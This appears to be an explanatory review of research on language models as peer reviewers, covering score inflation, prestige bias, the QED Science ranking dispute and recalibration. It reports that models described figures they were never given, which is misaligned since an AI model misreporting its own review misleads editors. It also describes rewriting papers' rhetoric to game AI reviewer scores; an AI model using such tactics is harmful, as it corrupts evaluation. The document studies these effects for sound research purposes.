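A larger experiment with newer reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, found smaller and less regular effects. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions into 4,080 versions. They increased and decreased six features of the writing, such as the boldness of its novelty claims and the complexity of its sentences.

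Strengthening a feature of a paper's writing raised its score by 0.16 points on average, and weakening one lowered it by 0.14. How the paper framed its evidence and novelty mattered most, while vocabulary and sentence structure had almost no effect. The largest average gain from changing a single feature was 0.93 points, but some changes meant to help a paper lowered its score. Changing all six features at once raised scores substantially with one of the two rewriting models and almost not at all with the other. Each further rewrite helped less than the one before.

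Li and colleagues also found that papers with low scores tended to score higher after rewriting, while papers with high scores tended to score lower. Chance probably explains part of this, because an unusually low score is likely to be followed by a higher one even if the paper hasn't changed. Comparing the two opposite versions of the same paper avoids this problem.

Some sensitivity to framing is reasonable, since a reviewer should give authors credit for making an important comparison easy to find. The rewriting models could also reorganise the text and change tables, and their instructions to preserve the content were loose, so some versions may differ in substance. But authors and editors would find it hard to tell from a review that the writing had affected the score. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that the share of criticisms about clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than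 for people.

### An audit of two older models

Alharbi (August 2026) tested score calibration, error detection and the effect of authors' affiliations in a single experiment, reported in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two publicly downloadable models that can read images and were already old by then.

The sample was 165 ICLR 2026 submissions, which are too recent to be in either model's training data. It included 50 clear acceptances, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejections, based on human scores. ICLR's public copy of an accepted paper is the revised one, so Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for the versions that reviewers had seen. He found 16, which added 15 submissions to the sample. The models reviewed papers with and without figures, and under different affiliations. They repeated each review three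 times, for a total of 9,900 reviews.

The scores hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones:

| | Clear rejections | Borderline | Clear acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Both models, text only | 7.0–7.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 7.0–7.2 |

Adding the figures raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2. Qwen gave its highest group average, 8.1, to the papers with recovered versions, which people had scored 5.6 on average. Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor. Its decisions matched the conference's for 60.6% of the pairs of reviews, the same as a rule that accepts any paper with an average model score of at least 6.

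Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers to test whether the models would detect them. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, some reversed a conclusion, and others misdescribed a figure. With an ordinary prompt, the models found 12.1%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%.

Pixtral caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as text saying that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising. Qwen caught almost no contradictory numbers.

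Figures made error detection worse. With the ordinary prompt, adding them lowered Qwen's detection rate from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. Neither model reliably checked any of the visual errors against the figure. When the models received only text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given. An editor might reasonably take such a description as evidence that the reviewer had looked at the figure.

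Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged which errors the reviews had found, including its own reviews. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92.1%, so these overlapping roles probably didn't distort the results much. The low detection rates reflect the limits of these two models more than those of model reviewers in general, since GPT-5.5 found over 60% of a different set of injected errors with a one-sentence prompt. Newer models are worth testing for invented descriptions of figures too.

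Affiliations made almost no difference to the scores. Qwen gave papers an average of 7.43 without an affiliation, 7.44 with a prestigious one and 7.38 with an obscure one. Pixtral's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Error detection didn't change significantly either. However, the obscure institutions were fictitious, so the models had no reputation to react to. And a model that gives nearly every paper about a 7, whatever its quality, may not respond much to other factors either.

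### Prestige, seniority and gender

An earlier study, *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), did find a bias towards prestigious institutions. Nine models reviewed 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The researchers kept each paper the same and changed one detail about its author at a time. For affiliations, they used eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones.

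Affiliation usually didn't change the score. When it did, all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities more often. One review included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." For accepted papers, GPT-4o Mini gave the higher score to the highly ranked university in 15.3% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 6.2%, with ties in the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap, at 25.2% and 7.4%.

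The researchers also looked for preferences too weak to change the printed score. A model assigns a probability $P(r)$ to each possible score $r$, and these give an expected score,

$$\sum_r r \, P(r).$$

If a model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 6 and 40% to a score of 7, it prints a 6, but the expected score is 6.4. A more prestigious affiliation might raise the probability of a 7 to 45%, which would raise the expected score to 6.45, but the model would still print a 6.

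When Ministral 8B reviewed accepted papers, its printed scores for the highly ranked and lower-ranked universities tied in 94.2% of comparisons, but its expected score favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this hidden bias. These percentages show that the preference is consistent but not that it is large, because a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a win.

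Other signs of an author's status also raised scores. Every model gave higher scores more often to an author with 100 publications at leading venues than to one with none, and nearly all favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. Gender had smaller effects, which differed in direction between models.

A preference for highly ranked affiliations can change decisions. The model QwQ-32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they carried a highly ranked affiliation, and 17.5% when they carried a lower-ranked one. It moved 3.2% of the accepted papers below the threshold with the highly ranked affiliation and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one. These differences of about 4 and 5 percentage points matter to an author near the threshold.

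The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If every comparison that isn't a tie differs by one point, GPT-4o Mini's preference averages only 0.09 points (15.3% minus 6.2%). Alharbi found differences in the same direction, of 0.05 and 0.06 points between the prestigious and obscure affiliations, though they could easily be due to chance. All the models in both studies are old, so current ones may have a different bias or none.

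Human reviewing has the same kind of bias. *The Consequences of Peer Review Bias for Academic Careers* (Watve, 2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly shown an advantage for elite institutions and well-known authors when the research is of equal quality. *Science* accepted 11.6% of manuscripts whose corresponding author was at one of the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% of those from the least prestigious, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2026).

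Wealthier institutions may produce better papers, so that gap isn't a measure of bias. Outside reviewers may also have contributed little to it, since the journal's editors rejected about 83% of submissions before peer review.

Models probably mostly repeat a bias they learned from people. Someone would have to give models and human reviewers the same papers, with the same changes of affiliation, to find out whether models make it stronger or weaker. A model's bias is at least easier to limit than a person's. A journal can remove the names before the model sees the paper, though a model with web search might still find a preprint that has them.

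### The dispute over QED Science's ranking

A ranking can still look unfair after the names are removed, as QED Science (2026) found when it published "The 1%" in June 2026. The list contains the top 574 of 57,455 life-science preprints that the company had scored for originality and validity. It had removed identifying information before scoring the preprints, and said that its score didn't depend on reputation or institution.

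In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman counted the listed authors' affiliations. Harvard, Stanford, MIT and similar institutions were at the top, and nine of the top ten were American. He thinks the system learned the preferences of the experts whose feedback trained it, and that the ranking now makes those preferences look objective.

In *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, Spichak reports a similar complaint from Berkeley researcher Sina Booeshaghi, who found far too little work from Africa and South America. Oded Rechavi, QED Science's co-founder, replied that researchers at prestigious institutions are better funded and more established, so they are more likely to do high-quality research.

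Both explanations fit the list. Counting affiliations can't show which is right, partly because large institutions post more preprints. The share of each institution's preprints that made the list would be a better measure, but even that wouldn't separate quality from bias. One of Blekhman's readers commented that before calling the result biased, you have to say what an unbiased list would look like.

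Removing names prevents a model from rewarding the name itself, but the model can still reward things that money buys, such as a large number of experiments. The same reader complained that the tool gives too much weight to the amount of work and too little to the quality of the question. To test for this bias, specialists could grade anonymous preprints that received the same score but came from richer and poorer institutions. If they consistently preferred the preprints from poorer institutions, the score would be underrating those preprints.

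The company's own test addressed a different question, whether its score judges papers better than journal rank does. The company gave experts 100 cases in which its score disagreed with the rank of the journal that published the paper. Spichak reports that the experts reached a confident verdict in 70 cases and sided with the score in more than 64% of those, while QED Science gives 75% for "decisive cases". With 70 cases, a result of 64% has a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 75%, so experts probably do agree with the score more often than with journal rank when the two differ. But Blekhman objects that almost everyone already considers journal rank a poor measure of quality, and that the company chose both the papers and the experts. The code is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the method directly. Rechavi conceded that the ranking was "provocative" and "not the best way to do it".

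### Leniency and what recalibration can repair

Many models score papers higher than people do, but some recent ones score them lower. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, depending on the conference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models also gave scores that were much too high. GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did, and GPT-5.4-mini gave lower scores than people at all three conferences. Most models, including some that gave lower scores, also reported more confidence in their reviews than people did.

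These gaps depend on the papers as well as the model. About three-quarters of the ICLR 2025 submissions in that test were accepted papers, which people had scored highly, so a model that scores within a narrow range, as GPT-4o does, will look stricter there than on a typical sample. On the 60 randomly chosen papers in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, people gave an average score of 4.3, the Claude reviewer 6.1 and the GPT reviewer 7.3.

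If a model overrates every paper by the same amount, a journal can subtract that amount, but this doesn't help when the model gives good and bad papers the same score. In Alharbi's audit, taking 1.9 points off the text-only scores would bring their average close to the human average. Every group would then average between 5.1 and 5.3, whether people had given it 3.4 or 6.8.

The journal could also stretch the scores. Suppose the clear rejections averaged 7.0 and the clear acceptances 7.2, which is the most favourable case that fits the published range. The journal would have to multiply that difference of 0.2 by 17 to match the human difference of 3.4. This would also turn random variation of 0.1 points in the model's scores into 1.7 points.

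Any correction that keeps higher scores higher leaves the papers in the same order, so a conference that accepts the top quarter will accept the same papers. Correcting each field separately can change the order between fields, which may be worthwhile because *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that leniency varied by subject. But it can't fix a bad ranking within a field. In the test on 60 papers, the AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human ones, and no correction of this kind will do much to improve that.

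Asking the model to be stricter has similar limits. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, a strict prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers were no less sensitive to the writing. The score gap between versions with more and less of a writing feature was 0.34 points under the strict prompt and 0.27 under the standard one.

Recalibration can even lower the scores of authors who don't try to influence the model. Suppose half of all authors rewrite their papers to influence it and gain 0.45 points each. The average score rises by 0.225 points, and the journal subtracts that amount from every score to restore the old average. The authors who rewrote their papers keep half of their gain, and the others lose 0.225 points.
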